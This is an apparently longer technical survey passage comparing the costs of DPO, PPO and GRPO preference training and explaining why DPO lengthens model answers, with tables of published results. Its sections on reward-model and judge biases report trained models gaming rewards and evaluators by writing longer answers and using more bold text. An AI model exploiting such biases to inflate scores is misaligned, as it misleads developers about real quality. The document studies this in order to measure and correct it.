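The way developers generate rollouts matters even more. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, generation took over 95% of PPO's training time. The default setup generated responses to only 64 prompts at once, which leaves most of a large pod's arithmetic capacity idle. Raising the number of prompts to 512 let each pass through the model's weights serve eight times as many responses and cut training time from 60 hours to 12. The average benchmark score also fell, from 61.7 to 61.1, which the paper attributes to later updates in each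 batch using responses from a slightly outdated policy. A compromise with 256 prompts and four responses to each took 32 hours and scored 61.4.

PPO's policy training would have taken 12 hours, not much longer than DPO's 9, although the reward model would still have added about 10. Much of the gap in that paper therefore came from how the team ran generation. He et al. used vLLM, a program built for fast generation, and found a much smaller ratio, which fits this explanation.

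Response length also affects training time. He and colleagues allowed at most 256 new tokens on HH-RLHF, whereas *Unpacking DPO and PPO* allowed 1,024. Agents that use tools take longer still because they also wait for the tools to respond. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) compared training steps for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools. A GRPO step took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a step of the paper's DPO variant took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step. GRPO therefore took 8.5 times as long per step as the DPO variant, compared with 1.6 times in He and colleagues' short dialogues.

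Some published GPU-hours are also estimates of what an efficient system would use, not measurements of what the run used. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares PPO with GRPO, leaves out idle GPU time and the initial training of PPO's critic. That training took about 0.5 GPU-hours for mathematics but about 50 for agents working in a computer terminal.

### Generating and labelling the pairs

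These training times don't account for the cost of collecting the preference data. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs, or about 30 cents a pair. If renting an A100 costs $2 an hour, their DPO run cost at most $24, so the human labels cost over 100 times as much as the training.

PPO needs the same labels for its reward model, so the cost of labelling does not favour either method, but it can far exceed the difference in training costs. At 30 cents each, 170,000 comparisons would cost $51,000, while PPO's extra 39 GPU-hours in He and colleagues' experiment would cost about $120 at $3 per H100-hour. The difference in computing costs matters more when models are very large, when projects need many training runs, or when labels are cheap or already exist.

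Labels from AI models are far cheaper than human labels. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid $12 per 1,000 comparisons when they used OpenAI's models as judges, and $6 when they replaced half of the labels with coin flips to imitate human inconsistency. The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). The cheaper labels produced a somewhat worse model. In human evaluations against an OpenAI model, the SFT model won 44% of comparisons, a PPO model trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%.

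Generating the responses takes little compute when they are short. Dubois and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in about 4 hours on eight A100s, or about 10,000 responses per GPU-hour. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would take about 2 GPU-hours.

Generating long responses from a large model can take longer than training on them. *DTDD* (2026) gives an example from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The offline route took 26.9 hours to generate the larger model's responses and 11.7 hours for SFT on them. The online route used more GPU-hours (88 against about 66) but reached a comparable result in 22 hours, less time than the offline route took to generate its data. Offline DPO on newly generated long responses would have the same delay.

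Developers can avoid much of this cost. Public datasets such as HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are free to use, and developers can reuse a dataset across training runs. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 recipe also needs no separate labelling, because the model that wrote a response determines its label.

### Hyperparameter searches

The figure for one successful run also excludes the runs developers need to find good settings. He and colleagues list the values they searched for each method. The table shows how much compute it would take to try every combination, including five learning rates for the reward model, based on the GPU-hours they measured.

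| Method | Combinations | GPU-hours for the policy | GPU-hours for the reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24 | 449 | 0 | 449 |
| GRPO | 15 | 271 | 63 | 334 |
| PPO | 15 | 684 | 63 | 746 |

He and colleagues may not have run every combination, so these totals only illustrate how a search can change the comparison. GRPO becomes cheaper than DPO because every run can use the same reward model and its search covers fewer settings. PPO's cost falls from 3.1 to 1.7 times DPO's. With 24 combinations for each method, PPO would cost about 2.6 times as much as DPO.

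A PPO run can also go wrong in more ways than a DPO run. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that training PPO for more than one pass over the prompts did not help and sometimes made the model collapse entirely. Repeated updates on the same batch of rollouts also made training unstable. The paper's DPO tuning covered three values of β and three learning rates, and the values chosen were ones that earlier projects had already used.

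### Online and iterative DPO

Online DPO requires much of the computation that offline DPO avoids, because the policy has to generate both responses in each pair and a reward model or another judge has to compare them. In the worked example with 8-billion-parameter models, generation and scoring raise the computation for a pair from 6.4×10¹³ to 9.6×10¹³ operations, the same as two GRPO rollouts. Online DPO can still take less computation per prompt than GRPO because, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* points out, it needs only two responses, fewer than GRPO usually does.

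Ultra-DPO, proposed by He and colleagues, trains on the human-labelled pairs as usual, but also samples two new responses to each prompt, scores them with DPO's implicit reward, and trains on those too. This took 27.88 GPU-hours, 49% more than offline DPO.

That percentage may not apply to other setups. Two extra responses of the same length should more than double the number of operations, so the sampled responses were probably shorter than the dataset's, or the offline run used its GPUs less efficiently. Ultra-DPO also needs no separate reward model, whereas online DPO often does. Based on He and colleagues' measurements, training a reward model and then running DPO on as many pairs as in the offline run would take 31.2 GPU-hours. This is slightly more than GRPO's total, even without the time online DPO needs to generate responses.

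Extra sampling can still save money if it reduces the need for human labels. Ultra-DPO with half of the HH-RLHF labels had a higher win rate than any other method did with all of them. At AlpacaFarm's prices, half of those labels would cost about $25,000, far more than 9 extra GPU-hours would.

Iterative DPO is a compromise between offline and online training. The policy stays fixed for a whole round, so separate machines can generate and label responses in parallel without waiting for each training step. Longer intervals between policy updates should give larger speedups, according to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, though the paper does not measure them. Meta's Llama 3 team trained mainly on the newest preference data, collected with the best models from previous rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This approach requires new human labels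 in every round, which makes each round expensive.

### What developers chose

Meta's team tried PPO and other online methods but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The Tülu 3 team called DPO "more economical" for preference training and used it for most of its experiments, because each new attempt with PPO also involved a reward model. The team noted that PPO might have done better with more compute or tuning. It used PPO mainly for tasks where a program could check the answer, which removes the need for a learned reward model.

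For agents, the fees for outside services can matter as much as GPU time. *OffSeeker* (2026), which presents a model that searches the web to answer research questions, describes a preliminary test of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Large bursts of searches also risked hitting rate limits. The paper argues for offline training partly because it avoids these fees during training, although collecting the original data still requires paid searches.

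### Is DPO expensive?

DPO used less compute than PPO in all four measurements, although the AlpacaFarm difference is too small and too approximate to be strong evidence. It is reasonable to expect DPO to use a third as much compute as PPO when generation is efficient and responses are short. A tenth as much or less is plausible when responses are long or generation is slow.

How much DPO saves over GRPO depends on the task. For short responses, the only saving may be that DPO doesn't need a reward model, and that saving disappears if the team already has one or can check answers with a program. For long responses and agents, offline DPO takes much less compute to train, if suitable data already exist.

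DPO takes more computation than SFT. *Agentic-DPO* measured 1.6 times SFT's time per step for its variant of DPO, and the operation count for standard DPO is 2.7 times SFT's per example. Total training time can still be modest, even on consumer hardware. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on four RTX 3090 GPUs, and three passes over 64,000 pairs took 6 hours and 10 minutes. Adding an SFT term to the loss took only 2 minutes more, because DPO already computes the probabilities that the term uses.

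**DPO takes slightly longer to train than methods that have no reference model.** *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training times of 4 hours 20 minutes for DPO and 3 hours 11 minutes for SimPO, which has no reference model, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four A100s. SimPO took 27% less time, close to the 25% expected from the operation count. But *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) found almost no difference, with 4,125 seconds per epoch for DPO and 4,129 for SimPO. Caching the reference model's outputs before training would explain this. SimPO's extra tuning can also cancel the saving, since He and colleagues' search ranges allow 120 hyperparameter combinations for SimPO, five times as many as for DPO.

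## Why DPO produces longer responses

DPO can double the length of a model's answers even when the preferred answers in its training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using the HH-RLHF dataset and a set of human-ranked summaries of Reddit posts.

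| Mean length in tokens | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 | 3.9 | About 74 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 2.7 | About 14 |

The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. For the Reddit summaries, the average answer was more than two standard deviations above the mean length of the chosen summaries.

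Park and colleagues trained models with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each. Lower values of β gave longer answers, and most of the increase in length came early in training. On HH-RLHF with β at 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch and kept getting longer over the two epochs of training.

A model can move further from the reference model, as a lower β allows, without writing longer responses. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss, models trained with a low β produced answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a β of 0.5, despite a higher KL divergence. The cause of the longer responses must therefore be something more specific than drift from the reference model.

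### A small preference for length in the labels

Preference labels tend to favour the longer response. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the longer response won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (answers to general questions, compared by people), 59.6% in StackExchange answers ranked by votes, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. Annotators may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, which often contain more information. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe features like length as partly informative about quality, which makes them hard to remove cleanly.

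Such a slight preference for longer answers could double their length because the objective that DPO and PPO share amplifies small differences in reward. For a rough calculation, suppose the reward depends only on length and rises by a small amount $s$ for every token. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $\exp(s|y|/\beta)$, up to a constant. If the reference model's response lengths follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, this raises the average length by $sv/\beta$.

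The same $s$ and $v$ determine the length gap in the training data. If both responses in a pair come from the reference model and one is $D$ tokens longer, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a probability of winning of about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{sD}{4}$. Averaged over all pairs, chosen responses are then $sv$ tokens longer than rejected ones. Substituting this gap for $sv$ gives

$$\text{increase in average length} \approx \frac{\text{average chosen length} - \text{average rejected length}}{\beta}.$$

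| Predicted increase in tokens | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (gap of 3.9) | 8 | 39 | 78 |
| Reddit summaries (gap of 2.7) | 5 | 27 | 54 |

With β at 0.1, answers would become about 50% longer on HH-RLHF and 75% longer on the Reddit summaries. At 0.05, they would double in length on HH-RLHF and reach two and a half times their original length on Reddit. These figures are rough because real lengths are skewed, the responses in a dataset often come from other models, and training stops before the optimum. Still, a gap of a few tokens could account for much of the growth Park and colleagues measured. The calculation applies equally to PPO.

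Length is also an easy pattern to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models over several epochs and found that, for most pairs, the two responses' scores stayed close. When a reward model scored one response much higher, it was usually the longer one, even when the shorter one was labeled as better. The DPO loss has the same form, so DPO may well learn length first too, which would fit the rapid early growth in response length.

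Labels that favour short responses remove the effect. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, where a brief refusal is often the best answer. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO with this reward model did not make responses longer.

### Biases from reward models

When developers use a reward model to label pairs for DPO, the policy can learn that model's biases. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested this in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They used the model to be trained to generate five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. A reward model then scored the responses, and for each prompt the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

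The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B-it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. For two of the rows, Shinoda and colleagues reduced the reward models' scores in proportion to response length.

| Reward model used for labels | Longer response won | Average length (characters) | Bold markers per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 1,323 | 14.8 |
| GRM, 2B | 54.9% | 1,538 | 21.2 |
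| FsfairX, 7B | 63.2% | 1,612 | 18.6 |
| INF, 70B | 50.8% | 1,669 | 19.8 |
| GRM with length penalty | 25.7% | 1,194 | 18.3 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 41.1% | 1,346 | 15.3 |

The GRM rows give the clearest evidence that DPO's effect on answer length depends on the labels. The responses, policy and loss were the same in both rows, but one set of labels made answers 16% longer and the other made them 10% shorter.

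The INF result is harder to explain, because longer responses won only 50.8% of the time but answers became 26% longer, the largest increase in the table. One possibility is that chosen responses were still longer on average. This would happen if, for example, they were 500 characters longer than the rejected response when the longer one won, but only 200 characters shorter when the shorter one won. Another possibility is that DPO itself adds some length when the labels are balanced. The results for the FsfairX labels with a length penalty are consistent with this, because answers grew slightly even though the shorter response usually won. The percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

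Among pairs that differed in their use of bold text, all three unmodified reward models gave the higher score to the response with more bold about two-thirds of the time. The trained models also used 26–43% more bold markers, though much of this increase reflects longer answers. With FsfairX and INF, bold text grew only a little faster than length. With GRM, it grew by 43% while length grew by 16%, so that model used bold more densely.

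The policy did not learn every bias in the labels. INF favoured the response with more exclamation marks in 65% of pairs, but the policy used slightly fewer of them after training.

Newer reward models may also have the opposite length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words, correct answers padded to about 480 words, and incorrect answers of about 180 words. An older reward model scored correct answers above incorrect ones far more often when the correct answers were padded. Several newer models did so less often when the correct answers were padded. The paper notes that developers had trained these newer models on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers. DPO on labels from such a reward model could make answers too short, at least in mathematics.

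### An implicit reward that adds up over tokens

Biased labels would affect any preference method. A second explanation concerns DPO's implicit reward. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum, as *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) sets out:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

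Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratio averages 0.05 per token. A 200-token answer then has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 200 × 0.05 = 1.0, and a 400-token answer has 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference of 1 gives the longer answer a 73% chance of being preferred, although the policy has raised token probabilities by the same amount on average in both. If the reward used the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum, each answer would have a 50% chance. *Limite 1B* (2026), a paper on a small language model, uses the average in its DPO loss for this reason.

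However, summing magnifies the implicit reward of a longer answer whether it is positive or negative, so it does not always favour length. If the average log-ratio were −0.05, the 400-token answer would have a reward of −2.0 and the 200-token answer −1.0, making the shorter one the predicted winner. There must be another reason why the effects of training on long chosen responses and long rejected responses do not cancel out.

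Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer an explanation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}.$$

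Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so longer responses usually have much lower probabilities. When the chosen response is longer, the ratio is large, and Liu and colleagues conclude that training mainly raises that response's probability. When the rejected response is longer, training mainly lowers its probability, which does not necessarily make the model write the shorter one instead. Pairs with a longer chosen response therefore lengthen answers more than pairs with a longer rejected response shorten them.

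The first half of this argument has a weakness. When training changes the model's parameters, the probability of a very unlikely response also changes very little in absolute terms, so the two effects cancel. In the DPO gradient given earlier, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have the same weight, whatever their lengths. But the gradient of a 400-token response adds up twice as many terms as that of a 200-token response, so long responses can have more influence on the update.

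The second half is more convincing because raising the probability of a long answer trains the model toward specific text, while lowering that probability doesn't determine what the model writes instead. This asymmetry could also explain why Shinoda and colleagues saw answers get longer with nearly balanced labels, though their experiment did not test it. Liu and colleagues found that more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO, so results from small models like Pythia 2.8B may overstate the problem for larger ones.

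### The implicit reward on the model's own answers

Park and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which DPO learns a reward that works on its training data but fails on other text. They found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length for responses in the dataset, but that length explained 30–46% of its variance for answers the trained models had written. They see this as the counterpart of a PPO policy exploiting errors in its reward model.

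This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some correlation between length and implicit reward should appear in any model that training has changed. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence from the reference model, which can't be negative, and the same is true at each token. On average, every additional token either adds to the implicit reward or leaves it unchanged, even if the policy has no preference for long answers. This does not apply to responses from the dataset, which the policy did not generate, so their log-ratios can easily average below zero.

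Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, shows the same pattern. *LaSeR* (2025) took 32 of its solutions to one competition mathematics problem and compared their probabilities under this model and its base model. In every solution, the total log-ratio rose as tokens accumulated, and longer solutions generally ended with higher totals. Since incorrect solutions tend to be longer, *LaSeR* warns against using this total to pick the best solution.

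Offline DPO also never computes the implicit reward of the policy's own answers during training, so the correlation between that reward and length can't drive the policy towards longer answers the way a biased reward model does in PPO. A fixed dataset may still contribute to verbosity by leaving unusually long answers uncorrected, part of a more general problem with responses outside the data.

The correlation becomes harmful when developers use the implicit reward to label new responses. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) did this with responses sampled from a DPO model, and the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The UltraFeedback dataset showed almost no length gap. Another round of DPO on the new pairs would teach the model to write even longer answers, unless developers corrected the labels first. Ultra-DPO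 labels new samples in the same way and could have the same problem.

### Length growth under PPO

PPO makes responses longer as well. Singhal and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on all three of their datasets and, in an appendix, with DPO on the same data. These are the average lengths in tokens:

| Dataset | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 164 | 230 |
| StackExchange | 203 | 248 | 257 |
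| RLCD | 59 | 68 | 94 |

DPO's answers were shorter than PPO's on every dataset. The StackExchange result is weak evidence, because both methods came close to the 256-token response limit. On the other two datasets, DPO lengthened answers by 64% and 15%, compared with 130% and 59% for PPO.

The reward models account for much of the increase in response length during PPO. Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. The gain in reward within bands was 53% of the overall gain on StackExchange, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT, where nearly all of the gain therefore came from writing longer answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a similar problem on HH-RLHF, where a reward model's scores for 4,000 SFT responses correlated strongly with length.

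PPO's settings also affect response length. Tripling the KL penalty reduced the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 120 tokens, shorter than DPO's 164, but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The ranking might therefore change if DPO and PPO were compared after moving equally far from the SFT model.

*Back to Basics* (2024) reports the opposite ranking. With Llama-7B on HH-RLHF, DPO's answers averaged 104 tokens and PPO's averaged 16.5. But this PPO model was poor, winning 32% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses while DPO won 62%, so its short answers are not a good argument for PPO.

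The same experiment includes a better comparison, between DPO and RLOO, an online reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. With four responses per prompt, RLOO had a 64% win rate and its answers averaged 61 tokens. DPO's answers used 72% more tokens and had a slightly lower win rate. This suggests that DPO can be wordier than a well-tuned online method, though the experiment covers only one model and one dataset.

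Few studies report response lengths for DPO and PPO trained on the same preferences. These two small studies disagree, so they don't support the claim that DPO is generally more verbose than PPO. Raheja and Pochhi attribute this kind of length growth to a biased reward combined with too little regularization, and either method can have both problems.

### Judges that favour long answers

Developers usually compare models by win rate, with another language model as the judge. Such judges often favour longer answers, so a model can appear to improve when its answers only get longer. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer.

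In Park and colleagues' HH-RLHF run, DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, just as its answers almost doubled in length, and further training brought no improvement. They suspect that the judge was rewarding length, which would explain why DPO often seems to reach its best performance so early. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate would also have meant choosing a model that gave longer answers.

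DPO's measured benefit is smaller but still positive after controlling for response length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured the effect of DPO on Tülu 2 models using AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions, then repeated the measurement with comparison answers of similar length.

| Gain in win rate from DPO (percentage points) | Ordinary comparison | Answers of similar length |
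|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Matching length removed about a third of the gain for the smallest model and a sixth for the largest. Controlling for length can remove more of the gain. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma on FsfairX's labels, Gemma's ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 18 percentage points, but its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length, rose by only 7.

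Length can also obscure comparisons between versions of DPO. *BA-DPO* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on the human-labeled dataset MultiPref and found that the judge ranked the methods by answer length, longest first. DPO scored 6.5, and the paper's own method, whose answers were shorter, scored 6.1. The paper acknowledges that the shorter answers could explain the lower score.

Judges don't reward every kind of extra length, though. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and picked the longest. With 50% expected by chance, it beat an ordinary SFT answer in 57% of comparisons on StackExchange, but only 52% on RLCD and 48% on WebGPT.

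Singhal and colleagues then ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting models beat the SFT model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on WebGPT, StackExchange and RLCD. Ordinary PPO, with a learned reward model, won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary PPO's, so the judge's preference must have depended on something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers instead. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

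A higher win rate than the SFT model is therefore poor evidence that preference training with PPO or DPO has taught a model much about what people want. In these experiments, a reward that did not depend on the content of an answer did almost as well.

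## Methods that reduce length, and what they give up

Researchers have proposed several changes to the DPO loss that shorten answers. Ordinary win rates are a poor measure of these methods, because a judge that favours long answers will mark down any method that shortens them. Most papers on the subject therefore report length-controlled win rates.

### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline model's. They fit a regression to the judge's choices, in which the chance of model $m$ beating baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ is

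$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\frac{|y_m|-|y_b|}{s} \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first term is the difference in overall quality. The second is the effect of the difference in length. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function stops very large differences from counting much more than large ones. The third term allows for some prompts being harder than others. Setting the second term to zero and averaging over AlpacaEval's prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

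To test the measure, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The ordinary win rate of a GPT-4 Turbo model rose from 22.9% with the concise instruction to 64.3% with the detailed one, while its length-controlled rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

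The adjustment is less effective for some models. For an older version of GPT-4, the gap between results with concise and detailed instructions only shrank from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points. Part of that gap may be justified, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful. The adjustment also relies on extrapolation when nearly all of a model's answers are much shorter than the baseline's, because the regression then has few equal-length comparisons to fit. Methods that shorten answers a lot are most exposed to this problem.

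### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues proposed R-DPO, which subtracts a fixed amount α from the reward for every token. The policy then maximizes $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, minus the usual KL penalty. Repeating DPO's derivation with this reward gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big).$$

When the chosen response is longer, the new term explains part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. The term changes the weight of each pair's gradient but not its direction. With α at 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and one whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.73.

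In R-DPO's best-known result, its win rates were higher than ordinary DPO's by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and close to 15% on Reddit summaries when both methods' answers had the same average length. R-DPO reached that length with a lower β, and at the same β the win rates did not differ significantly. The penalty seems to help mainly by letting the policy move further from the reference model without lengthening its answers.

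In the two-epoch HH-RLHF run by Park and colleagues, DPO's win rate peaked early, while R-DPO's kept rising. By the end, R-DPO had the higher win rate, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. The experiments used one small model. The judge was known to favor longer answers, which if anything makes R-DPO's result more impressive.

The benefits were smaller in tests on other models. *SimPO* compared R-DPO with DPO on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 0.5 to 2.3 points higher on three of them and 0.6 points lower on the fourth. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 3 to 6 points lower on three of the four.

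The penalty also needs retuning for each dataset. An α of 0.02 adds 0.2 to the margin for two summaries that differ in length by 10 tokens, but 4 for two long answers that differ by 200. In the second case, the starting weight is 0.98 if the shorter answer won and 0.02 if the longer one did, so the model learns almost entirely from pairs in which the shorter answer won. *BA-DPO* reports that with this α on MultiPref, answers shrank to an average of 138 tokens, less than half the starting model's average. The paper used 0.005 instead.

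### Comparing equal amounts of text

SamPO, proposed in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, targets the sum over tokens in DPO's implicit reward. For each pair, it takes the length of the shorter response, picks that many tokens at random from each response, and adds up the log-ratios of only those tokens:

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{SamPO}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t\in S(y)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad |S(y)|=\min(|y_c|,|y_r|).$$

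In the earlier example, DPO gave a 400-token response twice the implicit reward of a 200-token one. SamPO would give both about the same reward. Both responses would also contribute the same number of tokens to the gradient, but half of the longer response would have no influence on that update.

Developers can't safely reduce verbosity by training only on pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. In the SamPO paper, Tülu 2 13B was trained on about 27,000 such pairs from UltraFeedback. With DPO, its average score on five benchmarks fell from the SFT model's 49.7 to 40.6, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO prevented this collapse, scoring 33.9 on IFEval, but its average of 49.7 was no better than before preference training.

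On the full UltraFeedback dataset, SamPO removed only 30% of the length that DPO had added. Answers averaged 262 tokens for the SFT model, 372 for DPO and 339 for SamPO. SamPO's length-controlled win rate was 17.6%, compared with 15.0% for DPO. With Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, SamPO cut answers from 250 to 113 tokens and beat the SFT model more often than DPO did (83% compared with 74%). On Reddit summaries, SamPO also won more often than DPO, but its summaries were longer, at 70 tokens compared with 54.

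In the paper's human evaluation on a 72-billion-parameter model, annotators found 78% of SamPO's answers acceptable, compared with 72% of DPO's. This suggests that SamPO's answers are better, but not whether they are shorter, because the paper does not give their lengths.

LD-DPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, keeps every token but gives less weight to the later part of the longer response. If the shorter response has $\ell$ tokens, LD-DPO replaces a response's log-probability under the policy with

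$$\sum_{t\le \ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;+\;\kappa\sum_{t>\ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad 0\le\kappa\le 1.$$

Each token after token $\ell$ contributes κ times its usual gradient, so setting κ to 1 gives ordinary DPO and setting it to 0 ignores those tokens. The best κ for three chat models was between 0.3 and 0.6. Lower values made the answers worse, presumably because the end of a long answer often contains part of what made people prefer it.

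Liu and colleagues report a 10–40% reduction in length compared with DPO. They also tested the discount on only one response in each pair. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, discounting only chosen responses shortened AlpacaEval answers by 41 tokens, discounting only rejected ones shortened them by 42, and discounting both shortened them by 85. Long rejected responses seem to matter as much as long chosen ones, which complicates Liu and colleagues' theory that long chosen responses are the main cause of verbosity.

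### Averaging over tokens

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so the direction of its gradient is

$$\frac{1}{|y_c|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_r|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x).$$

SimPO averages a response's log-probability over its tokens, so a token in a 400-token response has half the influence of one in a 200-token response. Averaging matters more in SimPO than it would in DPO because SimPO has no reference model. Long responses have low total log-probabilities, but DPO subtracts the reference model's total, which is low for the same reason, so the effect largely cancels. Without a reference model or averaging, training has to raise the probability of a long chosen response a great deal before it scores above a short rejected one.

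The experiments in *SimPO* fit this account. Removing the averaging cut the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

SimPO does not consistently write shorter answers than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its answers were shorter than DPO's for one of the paper's four models and longer for the other three, by up to 26%. Its length-controlled win rates were higher on all four, by 4 to 6 points. Averaging the log-probability over tokens mostly fixes a problem that SimPO creates by dropping the reference model.

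SimPO can also make answers far too short. In the SamPO experiments with Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred response in the dataset offered to send links, while SimPO's model only agreed to help. The judge still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time. On Reddit summaries, where missing content is easier to notice, SimPO won only 33% of the time. The study kept most settings the same for all methods, so tuning SimPO better might have avoided some of these problems.

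Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratio over tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* tested a version that multiplies this average by the mean length of the two responses, which keeps the reward on its original scale. On Tülu 2 13B, this version removed 81% of the length that DPO had added, compared with 30% for SamPO, but its length-controlled win rate was 14.5%, compared with 15.0% for DPO and 17.6% for SamPO. The paper suggests that averaging hides useful differences between tokens.

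### The methods side by side

Liu and colleagues tested all four methods on six models. Each cell shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average answer length in tokens.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | SimPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 6.6%, 220 | 6.7%, 266 | 7.6%, 198 | 8.8%, 259 | 7.3%, 246 | 10.4%, 208 |
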